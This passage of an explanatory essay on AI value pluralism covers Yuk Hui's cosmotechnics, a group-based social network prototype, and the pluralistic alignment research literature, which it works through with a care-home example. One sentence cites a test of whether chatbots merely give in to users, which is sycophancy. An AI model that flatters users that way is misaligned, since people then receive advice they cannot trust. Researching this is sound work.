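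Tianxia doesn't remove the question of whose values count, because somebody has to determine what heaven requires. Hui told Gardels that, for Confucians, the sage can interpret heaven's constant changes and so recognize its mandate. Anyone who disputed the sage's interpretation would still be asking whose values count. Bashir also accepts that tianxia is unavailable to people with no conception of Heaven, so it can't be a remedy for most people now using AI.

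These problems don't refute the claim that alignment comes downstream, but the claim isn't much of an objection to Gabriel. Bashir says in a footnote that Gabriel already recognizes the point, and Gabriel's doubt about whether a system that maximizes a total could respect rights is a more specific argument of the same kind. Gabriel and Hui mainly disagree about what to do next. Gabriel looks for principles for AI that people with different values could all accept, while Hui wants those people to be able to develop different technologies.

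### Why Hui puts technology first

Hui describes three kinds of diversity: biodiversity, technodiversity and "noodiversity" (diversity of thought). Noodiversity covers the cosmologies, customs and values that develop in particular places. In the 2020 essay, Hui says that technodiversity conditions the other two, but also that all three depend on one another.

Hui argues more fully in *Machine and Sovereignty* that thinking relies on memory, much of which people keep in technical things such as writing. A way of thinking therefore lasts only if everyday techniques support it. Ways of thinking include ways of living with plants and animals, which people put into practice through technology. Pesticides, Hui's example, act on the same properties of insects everywhere, but using them may be beneficial in one place and disastrous in another. "Monotechnology", his term for a single technology whose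 users regard it as the only option, thus endangers local species and local knowledge about them.

Hui's argument about memory has a gap, because even if all thought needs some technology, different thoughts may not need different technologies. Plato and the poets he distrusted, for example, wrote in the same alphabet. The pesticide example is stronger because the harm is physical, but it may only show that people should adapt a technology to each place, which agronomists could do without a separate chemistry for each one.

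Hui also has a practical reason for starting with technology, which is that a different technical environment might last longer than goodwill. He thinks multiculturalism continued the Enlightenment ideal of tolerance, and that a moral solution of this kind is vulnerable to emotional manipulation.

Hui's criticism of digital democracy is also relevant to plural values in AI. Most people in rich countries have smartphones, so they could in principle vote on global questions by pressing a button. Hui objects that a choice between A and B eliminates options, whereas democracy should create them. Although he doesn't discuss this case, the same objection would apply to a company that asked the public to vote on its model's behaviour. A vote on whether the assistant should put safety or independence first can't produce a system that talks to the whole family unless that option is already on the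 ballot.

Open-source software disappoints Hui for a similar reason. Many programmers contributed to Android, Google's phone operating system, but Google decides which phones can install the new version. Hui would like people to "adopt" technology, by which he means using it for their own self-realization. At present, they mostly adapt to interfaces that others keep changing. By that standard, consulting people about an AI assistant's values is worth something, but much less than giving them the power to build another system.

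### A universal moral test

In his latest book, *Kant Machine*, Hui (2026) turns from technology to moral agency. He asks whether machines can be moral, and devotes a section to alignment. In a passage quoted by Roome (2026) in *Book Review*, he proposes a "Kantian Moral Test". Alan Turing's test was whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. A machine could pass a moral version of that test simply by talking well about ethics. To pass the Kantian test, it must legislate for itself, that is, give itself a moral law on the basis of reason.

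Kant's categorical imperative tells people to act only on maxims that they could will as universal laws. Lee argues that programming this principle into a machine would not be enough, because a machine that checked every maxim this way would still be applying a criterion that somebody else had given it. Lee thinks Hui moves too quickly from complexity to autonomy, but the two agree about the moral result. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam, Hui said in his July 2026 interview that a machine always follows rules that others have imposed on it. He concluded that people cannot outsource judgement to weapons that select targets, or to chatbots that tell them what they want to hear.

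This objection to alignment is separate from the one about differing norms. Even if every culture agreed about how to treat elderly parents, a model aligned with that agreement would be obedient but not moral. An alignment researcher could accept this and continue the same work. A daughter who asks a model about her father wants good advice, and it may not matter to her at all whether the model follows moral laws it gave itself.

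The test fits awkwardly with cosmotechnics, because Kant held that the moral law binds all rational beings, while Hui's definition of cosmotechnics allows the kind of morality to vary between cultures. The test and cosmotechnics are compatible if the test only sets a limit on machines. If every machine fails, the test imposes no culture's norms on anyone and leaves moral judgement to people, who may judge differently from one another.

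The test fits much less well as a definition of morality. Hui told Gardels that for the ancient Chinese, morality was virtue in harmony with dao, an appreciation of the kindness of heaven and earth, rather than an obligation to follow rules governing behaviour. Pao Ding does not fit Kant's model, since his excellence consists in following a structure he found in the ox. Kant would not count butchery as a moral test, but the duke took it as a lesson in how to live. In 2017, Hui observed that Kant assumed a single nature, and that universality is the view of a spectator and never of an actor.

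Hui is evidently aware of the difficulty. One section of *Kant Machine* is titled "Conflict of the Universals", and Roome reports Hui's view that no algorithm can settle such conflicts. Hui also distinguishes the universal from the merely homogeneous, so he can believe in universal truths while opposing uniform technology. But he would still need to explain why a test drawn from eighteenth-century Prussia should decide what counts as moral for everyone.

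Roome, writing from the standpoint of practical theology, also objects that the book places moral reasoning almost entirely within one rational mind, although people form their character slowly, in communities and through shared practices. This is awkward for Hui because one complaint about the care-home advice was that it treated a family's decision as one person's, and a moral theory centred on the solitary reasoner is not an obvious place to look for an alternative.

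### Who would build the other technologies

A call for each culture to develop its own technology could appeal to nationalists, and Hui is aware of the precedents. *Machine and Sovereignty* discusses the Kyoto School, a group of Japanese philosophers who saw modern technology as a symbol of Western decadence. They used the German jurist Carl Schmitt's idea of a *Großraum* (great space) to theorize Japan's wartime empire in Asia. The Russian ideologue Aleksandr Dugin applies the same idea to Eurasia. Hui rejects Dugin's programme and says a political form beyond the state could belong to a city, town or village. In the 2020 essay, Hui has more hope in scholars than in diplomats.

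Hui's emphasis on China makes this position harder to defend. Lovink (2017), in *For a Philosophy of Technology in China*, says Hui aims for a theory of "Chinese technicity" and quotes him saying that Chinese thought lags behind the country's technology. Hui answers that China was only his testing ground, and that every non-European culture should work out its own cosmotechnics. Some communities may still lack the means to do so. A village might adapt a language model, but it could hardly train one from scratch, and the institutions that can afford to are mostly large companies and states. Tan, in *Yuk Hui, 'Machine and Sovereignty'*, also finds that problems of sovereignty persist in Hui's approach.

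Hui himself raises the hardest version of the problem. A place that chose a different technical path might also have to develop weapons, or its neighbours could destroy it, as the French army destroyed the Paris Commune with Prussian help. He replies in *Machine and Sovereignty* that if people go on thinking this way, they will be unable to imagine any future except self-destruction. He adds that people can renounce technologies as well as adopt them, and recalls Kant's hope that commerce would restrain war. He may be right about where military competition leads, but his reply gives no country a safe way to be the first to renounce military technologies.

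Gardels challenged Hui to say what a Chinese cosmotechnics would look like, given that its main manifestations so far seemed to be "CRISPR babies and the surveillance state". (CRISPR is a gene-editing method.) Hui answered that a better algorithm for China's social credit system, or better 5G, would only add to the existing mono-technological culture. He thought the deeper question was whether Chinese thought could provide a new framework for what the West calls scientific progress.

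The answer is consistent, because a technology made in China need not express a Chinese cosmology. But if every unwelcome Chinese product counts as an example of the global monotechnology, then nothing China builds can count against Hui's theory. His best examples of an alternative, the butcher and the physician, are much older than modern industry. Hui told Gardels that he took people's jokes about "Daoist robots" as an invitation to think about how non-European thought might change the course of technology. A working modern system with different starting assumptions would be a better reply, and Hui has worked on one candidate, a prototype social network for groups instead of individuals.

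## A social network built from groups instead of individuals

Around 2012, Hui was a postdoctoral researcher at the Institut de recherche et d'innovation (IRI), which Bernard Stiegler had founded at the Centre Pompidou in Paris. He worked there with Harry Halpin, a computer scientist who also belonged to the World Wide Web Consortium, which maintains the web's technical standards. They designed a social network whose basic unit was a group with a shared project. Unlike the butcher's knife or Chinese medicine, this was modern software, so one can ask exactly what its designers changed.

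### Moreno's chart

In *Collective Individuation*, Hui and Halpin trace the idea of a social network to the psychologist Jacob Moreno, who founded sociometry, the measurement of relationships within groups. In the 1930s, Moreno studied a state training school for girls in Hudson, New York, where pupils were running away at fourteen times the normal rate. He asked them questions such as whom they wanted to sit next to, and drew a chart with a point for each girl and a line for each relationship. Moreno concluded that the school's dormitory assignments were causing conflicts. He used the chart to plan new assignments, and fewer girls ran away.

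A Facebook profile corresponds to one of Moreno's points, and a friendship to one of his lines. Hui and Halpin call this way of thinking "social atomism", because it treats individuals as fixed units and a group as the sum of individuals and their ties. They object that a community is more than that sum, and that families, clans and tribes are older than the notion of an autonomous individual. That history doesn't prove much about how to build a website. They are more convincing when they complain that Facebook let people set up a group page but gave them little help with doing anything together.

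Many programmers at the time thought the problem with Facebook was that one company held everyone's data, so projects such as Diaspora spread the data over many servers. In a longer version of the paper, a chapter in Lovink and Rasch's *Unlike Us Reader* (2013), Hui and Halpin answer that a profile with ties is the same thing on any server. They also describe how Facebook built its Like button with RDF, an open data format that other developers had hoped would let people carry their data from site to site. Facebook used RDF to describe web pages but stored the record of who liked them in its own central database. Openness and decentralization had not changed the basic picture of society as individuals connected by ties. Hui would later make a similar argument about multiculturalism, which he thinks leaves technology unchanged.

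### From Simondon to software

Hui and Halpin turned to the philosopher Gilbert Simondon for an alternative. Simondon held that people and their groups take shape together, in a continuing process he called individuation and compared to the growth of a crystal. On this view, a person is never a finished unit who then enters into relationships. Collective individuation is the part of this process in which belonging to a group keeps changing its members.

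Hui and Halpin thought a shared project could start this process. Their example is Ushahidi, a website that volunteers used after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti to collect text messages and map emergencies. Each message mattered because of what the volunteers were doing together, which is rarely true of a status update.

Still, nobody can deduce a website's design from Simondon's philosophy. In a commentary printed with Halpin's *The Philosophical and Technical Legacy of Bernard Stiegler* (2021), Samuel Huron, who worked at IRI in the same period, describes the route from concept to software as indirect and perhaps subjective. He recalls wondering whether an implementation of a concept still respected its main ideas. Hui and Halpin, for example, wanted to start from the group, whereas Simondon gives priority to neither the person nor the group. In their chapter for Lovink and Rasch, they added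 that they did not want to erase the individual, and gave Stalinist collectivism as an example of what to avoid.

### What the prototype changed

In Hui and Halpin's proposed network, users must belong to a project to make full use of the site. The members of a group decide on a goal and what would count as reaching it. They assign tasks to individuals or subgroups, and the site displays their progress. Groups can merge or split. Members hold discussions, write shared wiki pages, and tag their data so that they can search it. A group may let its members remain anonymous. Members share encryption keys so that even the people who run the servers can't read the group's data.

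Hui and Halpin described these requirements as sketches, and the software IRI produced seems to have been simpler. Its developers started from Crabgrass, a free program by the anarchist collective Riseup. Crabgrass gave small, invitation-only groups a common timeline, wikis, forums and file-sharing, but it confined each group to one server. IRI's version used XMPP, an open messaging standard, to connect groups on different servers. Halpin considers the lack of individual profile pages its key feature. Users had only their group's wiki, with discussion attached, so someone who joined alone would presumably have had little to do until she found a group.

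The Office of Naval Research Global, the international arm of the US Navy's research office, funded the work, according to IRI's project page, *SocialWeb*. The page lists Halpin and Alexandre Monnin as coordinators, Hui as the researcher, and Julia Anaya as the engineer responsible for implementation. Halpin and Lovink (2022), in *Another Social Network is Possible!*, give a slightly different account, in which Halpin led the design and various interns helped. The US Navy paid to extend software made by anarchists, which illustrates Klenk's problem about whose intention counts.

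The project page is also more favorable to Moreno than the paper is. IRI planned to keep his principle of organizing social life into "social atoms", which Hui and Halpin attacked, and expressed interest in where his ideas overlap with Simondon's.

### Ten people stored in two ways

The father from the care-home question and nine people around him illustrate what difference the basic unit makes. The nine are his daughter, her two brothers, two aunts, three grandchildren and a neighbour.

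A conventional social network could store ten people in two tables. The first has ten rows, one for each person's profile, with their name, town and posts. The second lists ties, which are pairs of people who have accepted each other as friends. Ten people form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so there are at most 45 ties.

A group-based network could instead store one group, whose project is to decide before next winter where the father will live. The group would have a list of its ten members, a list of tasks showing who has taken each one and whether it is done, and a shared page where members record what they have agreed.

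| What someone might look up | Ten profiles with ties | One group with a project |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the most friends among the ten? | Yes | No |
| Which two people aren't friends but have many friends in common? | Yes | No |
| What has the neighbour posted this month? | Yes | Only what she wrote for the project |
| What are these ten people trying to do together? | No | Yes |
| Who is staying with the father on Thursday night? | Only if somebody posted it | Yes, if it is a task |
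| What do they still have to do before they can decide? | No | Yes |

The ties don't show which groups exist. Three people who are all friends with one another may meet as a threesome or only in pairs, and the table has the same three rows either way. Ten people can form 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 different groups of two or more, and a list of at most 45 pairs can't record which of those groups exist.

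But a list of members also leaves out how they get along. All ten people appear on it as equals, even if one of the brothers and an aunt haven't spoken for years. Asking whom each person wants to sit next to, as Moreno did, would probably reveal this. At Hudson, the dormitories were the official groups, and Moreno learned what was wrong with them from the girls' individual preferences. That is a good reason to record individual ties, and it comes from the case Hui and Halpin chose as the origin of the problem.

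These differences affect values because whoever runs a network can only measure, rank or promote what the network records. With the first database, a company can try to increase the number of friendships, or sell advertising based on what each person likes. With the second, it could try to increase the number of finished projects, but it couldn't reward popularity because it would have no measure of it. The data structure therefore contains a value in the constitutive sense, since the choice of basic unit determines what can count as success.

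However, a database with this structure would serve values as different as solidarity and supervision. In their chapter for Lovink and Rasch, Hui and Halpin note that businesses were already paying high prices for similar tools, called "groupware". A family might use the list of tasks to share the nights fairly, while a manager might use the same list to see who is falling behind.

A programmer could also add groups, tasks and shared pages to the first database without deleting any profiles, and could then look up everything in the table above. So the exclusion is much easier to undo than one caused by a low bridge. Facebook's advertising business, which depends on profiles, and the habits of the people who use them are the parts that would be hard to change.

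### What became of it

Few people outside Stiegler's circle of students used the software, according to Halpin. Halpin and Lovink blame a lack of continued funding, which left Stiegler unable to employ the programmers he needed to compete with easy-to-use commercial networks.

They nevertheless credit the project with considerable later influence. Halpin later started work on social web standards at the World Wide Web Consortium, and parts of these now underlie the Fediverse, a network of independently run sites that exchange posts. He and Stiegler also set up NEXTLEAP, a European Commission project that worked on Messaging Layer Security, a standard for encrypting group conversations. Google and Facebook were planning to use the standard when Halpin and Lovink wrote their essay in 2021.

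Halpin was writing about his own work, in tributes to a mentor who had recently died, so it is hard to know how much the prototype contributed. The successors also kept less of the original idea than he suggests. A typical Fediverse site gives each person a profile and followers, which is the decentralized atomism that he and Hui said would never be enough. Messaging Layer Security treats the group as the unit to protect, but apps that use it can still give everyone a personal account.

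The prototype's failure to spread casts some doubt on one of Hui and Halpin's arguments. In their chapter for Lovink and Rasch, they attributed Diaspora's decline to its lack of tools for working together and contrasted it with Crabgrass and with Lorea, a network popular among Spain's Indignados protesters. Each of those networks had about 50,000 users and was growing. But activists already had groups and projects before they logged on. IRI's prototype also offered group tools, and hardly anyone adopted it. Lack of money may fully explain this, though Halpin and Lovink suggest that the project came too early and that a digital network can't replace a human one.

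With so few users, nobody can tell whether the design changed what people cared about. To find out, researchers would have to give similar groups the same job on both kinds of network and compare how they went about it, for instance whether the quietest member had more say when nobody had a profile. Halpin reports no such comparison, so the argument for an effect on people's values is still conceptual.

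### Another Android, or another technology

Hui suggested a demanding standard for technodiversity in an interview with Lovink (2019), *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century*. He asked whether the Chinese company Huawei, under pressure from the United States, would develop an operating system of its own or only "another version of Android coded in Chinese".

By that standard the prototype does poorly. It ran on the ordinary web and servers, combining existing free software with a standard messaging protocol. Even RDF, the format Hui and Halpin wanted for the group's data, represents everything as nodes and links. Their theory came from a French philosopher, and nothing in the design draws on a cosmology.

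The group-based network still differed from Facebook in its ontology, because replacing the individual with the group changed what the system could represent. Hui has also accepted much smaller differences as technodiversity. When the journalist Anders Dunker asked him whether local farming techniques would count, he said "Absolutely" and mentioned rotating crops and breeding insects that eat pests. In a 2026 interview with El País, he gave "different social networks" as an example of the alternatives people should think about, according to HumanxAI's *Yuk Hui and the Architecture of Algorithmic Control* (2026).

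The prototype is probably best described as a branch of an existing technical lineage, since it shares that lineage's methods and parts but rejects one of its starting assumptions. If a branch is enough for technodiversity, a company could supply some fairly easily by redesigning its accounts and databases. If Hui requires a separate lineage, this project doesn't qualify, and Gardels's challenge to name a modern alternative remains unanswered.

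The simpler version could still be useful. A company could attach its AI assistant to the family's project instead of the daughter's account, so that the father, brothers and aunts could all ask questions and read the replies. But the model would be the same, and all ten of them might read in its replies that the choice is the daughter's.

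## The 2024 roadmap for one model with many values

Researchers in pluralistic alignment start with the assistant's replies, whereas a shared family account would change only who reads them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, by Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, defined three ways one model could represent people who disagree, and three kinds of test for it. Much of the later research uses its terms.

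### How a single score erases a minority

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) had already made the roadmap's complaint about average preferences. It argued that systems which learn statistically fit averages by default, and so wash out conflicts between values. "Average" is slightly misleading, because an average would keep some trace of everyone. A simplified calculation shows how minority preferences disappear.

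Suppose half of the raters think the father should move to a care home, 30% would keep him at home with a paid carer, and 20% would have him move in with one of his children. Developers often train a reward model, a second network that gives each reply a single score and uses the scores to predict which of two replies raters will prefer. The gap between two scores represents the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one reply to the other. If raters prefer the care home to the paid carer by 50 to 30, the care-home reply scores higher by ln(50/30), or about 0.51, so the scores still reflect how divided the raters were.

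Developers then train the assistant to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The assistant maximises

average score − τ × (divergence from the starting model),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gave the three replies equally often, the best solution is to give each reply in proportion to its share of the raters raised to the power 1/τ. At τ = 1, the assistant splits 50/30/20, exactly like the raters. At τ = 0.25, it splits about 87/11/2. As τ approaches zero, every daughter hears about the care home.

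So an opinion held by a fifth of the raters can end up in only a fiftieth of the replies, although nobody set out to exclude it. LaCroix notes that people often call this kind of training democratic. But users of this assistant would hardly ever see the minority opinion, whereas outvoted citizens can usually still find theirs in a newspaper.

### Three forms of pluralism

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model is Overton-pluralistic if it responds to a question with all the reasonable answers and no others. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may add further limits, for example on safety.

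An Overton-pluralistic reply to the daughter would set out the case for the care home, the paid carer and the move to a child's house, and perhaps for letting her father stay where he is and accept the risk. The values in the reply come from W(x), so they depend on who decides which answers are reasonable. If that person sets the bar too low, the reply will present fringe opinions as equal to common ones, and if they set it too high, it may again leave out the view of the 20% who would take the father in.

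Steerable pluralism requires the model to adopt a perspective on request. Given a question x and an attribute a, such as a value, a school of thought or a culture, the model's answer M(x, a) must faithfully reflect a. If the daughter wrote that in her family children look after their parents at home, the assistant would help her work out who could cover the nights, without reopening the question of a care home.

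Here the value comes from the request, but how the model interprets a word like "Confucian" depends on its training. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes can reduce people to stereotypes. Someone must also decide which attributes to allow, since few people would want a model to adopt any hateful outlook a user requests.

Distributional pluralism requires the model to give each answer as often as some population G would:

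P_M(y | x) ≈ P_G(y | x).

If a hundred daughters asked, about fifty would hear that the father should move to a care home, thirty that he should have a paid carer and twenty that he should move in with a child, because the model's probabilities copy the spread of values in the population. This is useful for piloting a survey, one of the uses that Sorensen and colleagues suggest, but it is a strange way to give advice, since each daughter would get one answer more or less at random. Sorensen and colleagues accept that such randomness is unsuitable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, and they ask which population a general product like ChatGPT should match.

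The three forms can also conflict. A single reply can't both present every reasonable view and give only one, chosen with a probability that matches the share of people who hold it.

### What a good score leaves out

Distributional pluralism is the easiest form to measure. One common measure is the total variation distance, which Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, define as

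TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|.

It adds up the differences between two sets of shares and halves the total. The result is the smallest fraction of answers that would have to change for the two sets to match.

| | Care home | Paid carer | Moves in with a child | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| **Model A** | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.40 |
| **Model B** | 55% | 28% | 17% | 0.05 |

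For Model A the sum is ½ (0.40 + 0.22 + 0.18) = 0.40, and for Model B it is ½ (0.05 + 0.02 + 0.03) = 0.05. Forty in every hundred of Model A's replies would have to change, compared with five for Model B. By this measure, Model B is much more pluralistic.

But Model B could end every reply by telling the daughter that the choice is hers. The three answers differ about where the father should live, but all three could treat the decision as one person's. If the survey never offered "the family should settle this together", Model B isn't penalized for never suggesting it. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, adjusting the model's probabilities can't restore an answer that is missing altogether.

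A researcher who noticed the gap could add the missing answer to the survey, and the distance would then reflect any model's failure to give it. But the distance still wouldn't measure who receives the answers, because it compares only their content. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* that the single-voice chatbot is a design choice, separate from alignment work on the model. They propose showing several personas side by side, typically all run by the same model. The daughter would then see several advisers disagree, but she might still be the only person receiving their advice.

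A low distance can also hide errors about particular groups. In an invented example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, with 80% of one group and 20% of the other saying yes. A model that swaps the two percentages gets the overall 50/50 split right, for a distance of zero, but its distance from each group is 0.6. A correct split also doesn't show that the model represents people's reasons correctly. For example, two families may both keep a father at home, one out of duty and the other because care homes are expensive.

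### Three kinds of benchmark

Sorensen and colleagues also proposed three kinds of benchmark, the standard tests for comparing models. A *multi-objective* benchmark reports several scores without combining them. Suppose one assistant scores 8 for protecting the father's safety and 3 for respecting his liberty, while another scores 5 and 6. A Pareto improvement is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Neither assistant is a Pareto improvement on the other, so the benchmark ranks neither above the other. This fits Berlin's view that liberty and safety have no common scale.

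A *trade-off steerable* benchmark tests whether a single model can follow different weightings of its objectives. One weighting, f, might count safety for 70% and liberty for 30%, and another might reverse them. If M_f is the model when steered towards f, the benchmark adds up the scores f(M_f) over all the weightings. Sorensen and colleagues admit that this approach, like "most of machine learning", is incompatible with the view that values can't be traded off. The roadmap can therefore represent many opinions about how to weigh safety against liberty, but has more trouble with the opinion that they can't be traded off.

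In a *jury-pluralistic* benchmark, each member of a chosen jury rates a reply, and a welfare function combines the ratings. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of functions with a setting, α, for how much inequality matters:

w_α = ((1/n) Σ j_i^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)),

where j_i is the rating from juror i and n is the number of jurors. At α = 1 the formula becomes the geometric mean. Suppose the daughter, her brother and her father rate one reply 9, 8 and 1, and all three rate another reply 5. At α = 0 the function is an ordinary average, and the reply that the father hates wins by 6 to 5. At α = 1 it loses by about 4.2 to 5. As α grows towards infinity only the lowest rating counts, and it loses by 1 to 5. The ratings can't settle which α to use, so whoever sets it has made a judgement about fairness.

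A jury is the roadmap's closest equivalent to a family making a decision, but each juror rates alone and the function then combines the ratings. A family that talked first might reach an arrangement that none of them had thought of. Hui and Halpin found much the same fault in social networks, which treat a group as the sum of its members.

### Loss of variety after post-training

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues also tested their suspicion that post-training makes models less distributionally pluralistic. They compared base models with post-trained versions from the LLaMA, LLaMA 2, Gemma and GPT-3 families. They used 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international opinion surveys, and 120 from the Machine Personality Inventory, which asks how accurately statements such as "Make friends easily" describe the respondent. For each question, they averaged the probability that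 a model gave each answer option across five prompts, then compared the results with people's answers.

They measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each of two distributions with their average. Zero again means a perfect match. Model A from the care-home example would score 0.32 or 0.39, depending on the base of the logarithm, and Model B about 0.04.

| Model | US opinion: base | US opinion: post-trained | Personality: base | Personality: post-trained |
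|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (post-trained as Tulu) | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| LLaMA 2, 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA 2, 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Post-training made almost every model's answers less like people's, and the results for Japan and Germany were similar. The one exception was GPT-3 on personality, where Sorensen and colleagues couldn't confirm that the base model they tested was the one OpenAI had post-trained. Most of the other pairs differed only in their post-training, so the comparison is close to a causal test, and it points to post-training as the source of the change.

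The base models didn't match public opinion well either. The answers of Americans and Japanese people were only 0.26 apart, so Japanese answers were closer to American answers than any model's were. The base models' answers were also more spread out than people's, while those of most post-trained models were less so. On the opinion questions, average entropy, a measure of spread, was 0.96 to 0.99 for people in the three countries, 1.19 to 1.40 for the base models, and 0.51 to 0.81 for most of the post-trained models.

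Base models may therefore have scored better simply because they spread probability across more of the answers. Sorensen and colleagues checked this by shuffling each model's probabilities among the answers, which keeps the spread the same but changes which answers the model favors. The distances generally grew, so the base models had picked up at least something about what people think.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

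Newer models had the same problem. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. On GlobalOpinionQA, post-training raised the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance) from 0.094 to 0.270 for Gemma and from 0.088 to 0.274 for Qwen.

They also found that ordinary post-training made models less steerable. They gave models several examples, such as one person's survey answers, and asked them to predict the next one. Post-training lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only seven. On general tests of ability, which also came with examples, post-training mostly helped or made no difference. The post-trained models could still learn from examples, but the examples were less effective at overriding the models' existing tendencies.

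Spectrum Tuning, their remedy, is a different kind of post-training. Each training sequence describes a task and then gives many answers from the same source, such as one person's replies to a questionnaire, in random order. Training adjusts the model only on its predictions of the answers. Before the first answer, the sequence contains no information about the particular person, so the model predicts best by matching the distribution of answers in the population. With each further answer, it can improve its predictions by shifting towards the individual. The same training therefore rewards both distributional and steerable pluralism. The data came from more than 40 sources and covered over 90 tasks.

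Spectrum Tuning matched human or other target distributions better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one, using survey and other data that the models had not trained on. For Gemma on GlobalOpinionQA, the divergence from the target distribution fell to 0.077. The tuned models also gave more varied answers. When asked a hundred times for something with many valid answers, the tuned Gemma model gave an average of 40.5 different valid answers, compared with 6.2 for the better of its ordinary versions.

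This result shows that whether post-training narrows a model's answers depends on what the training rewards. However, the tuned models make worse assistants. They often ignored instructions such as a five-word limit, and they scored below ordinary post-trained models on general tests. Sorensen and colleagues raise the possibility that giving the single best reply and representing a range of people conflict so deeply that each needs its own model. Their experiments used models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, so it's unclear whether the conflict is as sharp in the largest models.

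*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates answers for a given country and question without changing the model's parameters or using survey answers. Its program divides the population into groups by age and gender and, where relevant, by education, religion and ethnicity. A language model generates a typical person for each group, then several perspectives that person might hold. A model answers the question once from each perspective, and the program averages the results. With Qwen3-14B, the method's Jensen–Shannon distance across 28,763 country-question pairs was 0.276, down from 0.337 for Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines several models.

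The details make it hard to see this as representation. Counting every group equally worked slightly better than weighting groups by size, which is odd if the groups stand for real parts of a population. Wu and colleagues found larger errors for larger groups, which helps explain this result. The opinions are also a language model's guesses about what, for example, a 50-year-old Buddhist woman would think, so nobody in the group has had a say. And because the list of attributes doesn't include households, the method can't form a group of the ten people who have to settle the care-home question, though it could estimate how middle-aged Japanese women would answer it.

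Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to present many perspectives without a special prompt. Their reward depends mainly on how many perspectives from a reference list the reply covers. A smaller part, weighted one to five, rewards perspectives that differ from one another. Without that part, a model learned to raise its coverage by writing ever longer replies. On their own test, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 47.2, while OpenAI's far larger GPT-5.4, explicitly told to be pluralistic, scored 39.2. On an outside benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher, 0.441 to 0.428.

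An OpenAI model wrote the original perspectives in the reference list, and people then reviewed them, though Fu and colleagues call them "human" perspectives. Reviewers can remove a bad perspective more easily than they can notice a missing one, so an earlier language model largely determined the Overton window in this experiment.

Overton pluralism has received less attention in the wider field. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers with a clear pluralistic aim and real human data to check it against. Counting a paper once for each combination of aim and population it tested, they recorded 18 cases of distributional pluralism, 16 of steerable pluralism and only four of Overton pluralism. None of those four examined whether countries or groups differ in which answers they consider reasonable. That is a serious gap for the care-home question, since a reply that one community finds obviously reasonable,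 such as a daughter giving up her job, may be unacceptable to another.

### Who may decide

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, separates two levels of choice. First-order choices are about which values to put into a system and how. Developers have to decide what counts as a value, which people to ask, whether to record preferences between replies or agreement with principles, and how to combine the results. Second-order choices are about who has the authority to make those decisions and by what process. In an October 2024 talk, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, she said that developers had been making the first-order choices somewhat at random, on unstated assumptions about legitimacy.

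Kasirzadeh warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which superficial variety hides a system's single underlying set of values. Model B could be an example if its maker advertised the distance of 0.05 but didn't disclose who had written the three answers. She proposes "value cards" to record the choices behind a system. On her account, a system's values lie in those choices and in the authority behind them, and a closer match to survey answers wouldn't by itself make either legitimate.

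The roadmap mostly concerns the first level and explicitly leaves open whom or what to align models with. That is a reasonable division of labour, but its definitions still raise the second-level question of who decides whether an answer is reasonable or who chooses the jury. Measurement raises a similar question. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes a test of whether chatbots change their position for "principled" reasons or merely give in to the user, and concedes that annotators may disagree about what counts as principled. Deciding who may decide could go on forever, but in practice people stop at some institution that they can challenge later. Kasirzadeh's distinction is most useful for asking whether such an institution exists.

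Engelmann and Movva (2025), in *LLMs' Pluralistic Compatibility*, instead distinguish procedural pluralism, which builds pluralistic principles into a model's development, from behavioural pluralism, which concerns the values the model expresses in conversation. Either can occur without the other. A company could consult thousands of families and end up with an assistant that always recommends a paid carer, because that was the compromise the families reached. Five engineers could build an assistant that explains ten views of filial duty without consulting anyone outside their office. Someone who tested only the assistants' replies would think the engineers' assistant was the pluralistic one, even though the company had consulted far more people.

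*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) challenges the assumption that representing people's values is good. It accepts the criticism of averaging, but holds that preferences can be coherent and locally legitimate and still harm a society. Negotiation doesn't remove the problem, because a fair procedure among people with harmful values may endorse those values. The objection is strong against distributional pluralism, which would reproduce a common prejudice at the rate people hold it, but weaker against the other two forms, which allow for limits. On this view, the values that matter belong in a minimum standard that takes priority over anyone's preferences, and someone still has to write that standard.

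### Doing the task instead of defining the good

Some alignment researchers think the field doesn't need a theory of whose values count. They think engineers could aim for a general method for building systems that carry out a particular task in the way the person who set it meant. Such a system wouldn't need a definition of the good. People would decide what to use it for as they do with other technology, through markets, regulation and public pressure. This goal is more modest than writing down what is good and building a machine to maximise it. With that approach, a small mistake could be disastrous, and it would be reckless to consult only one philosophical tradition.

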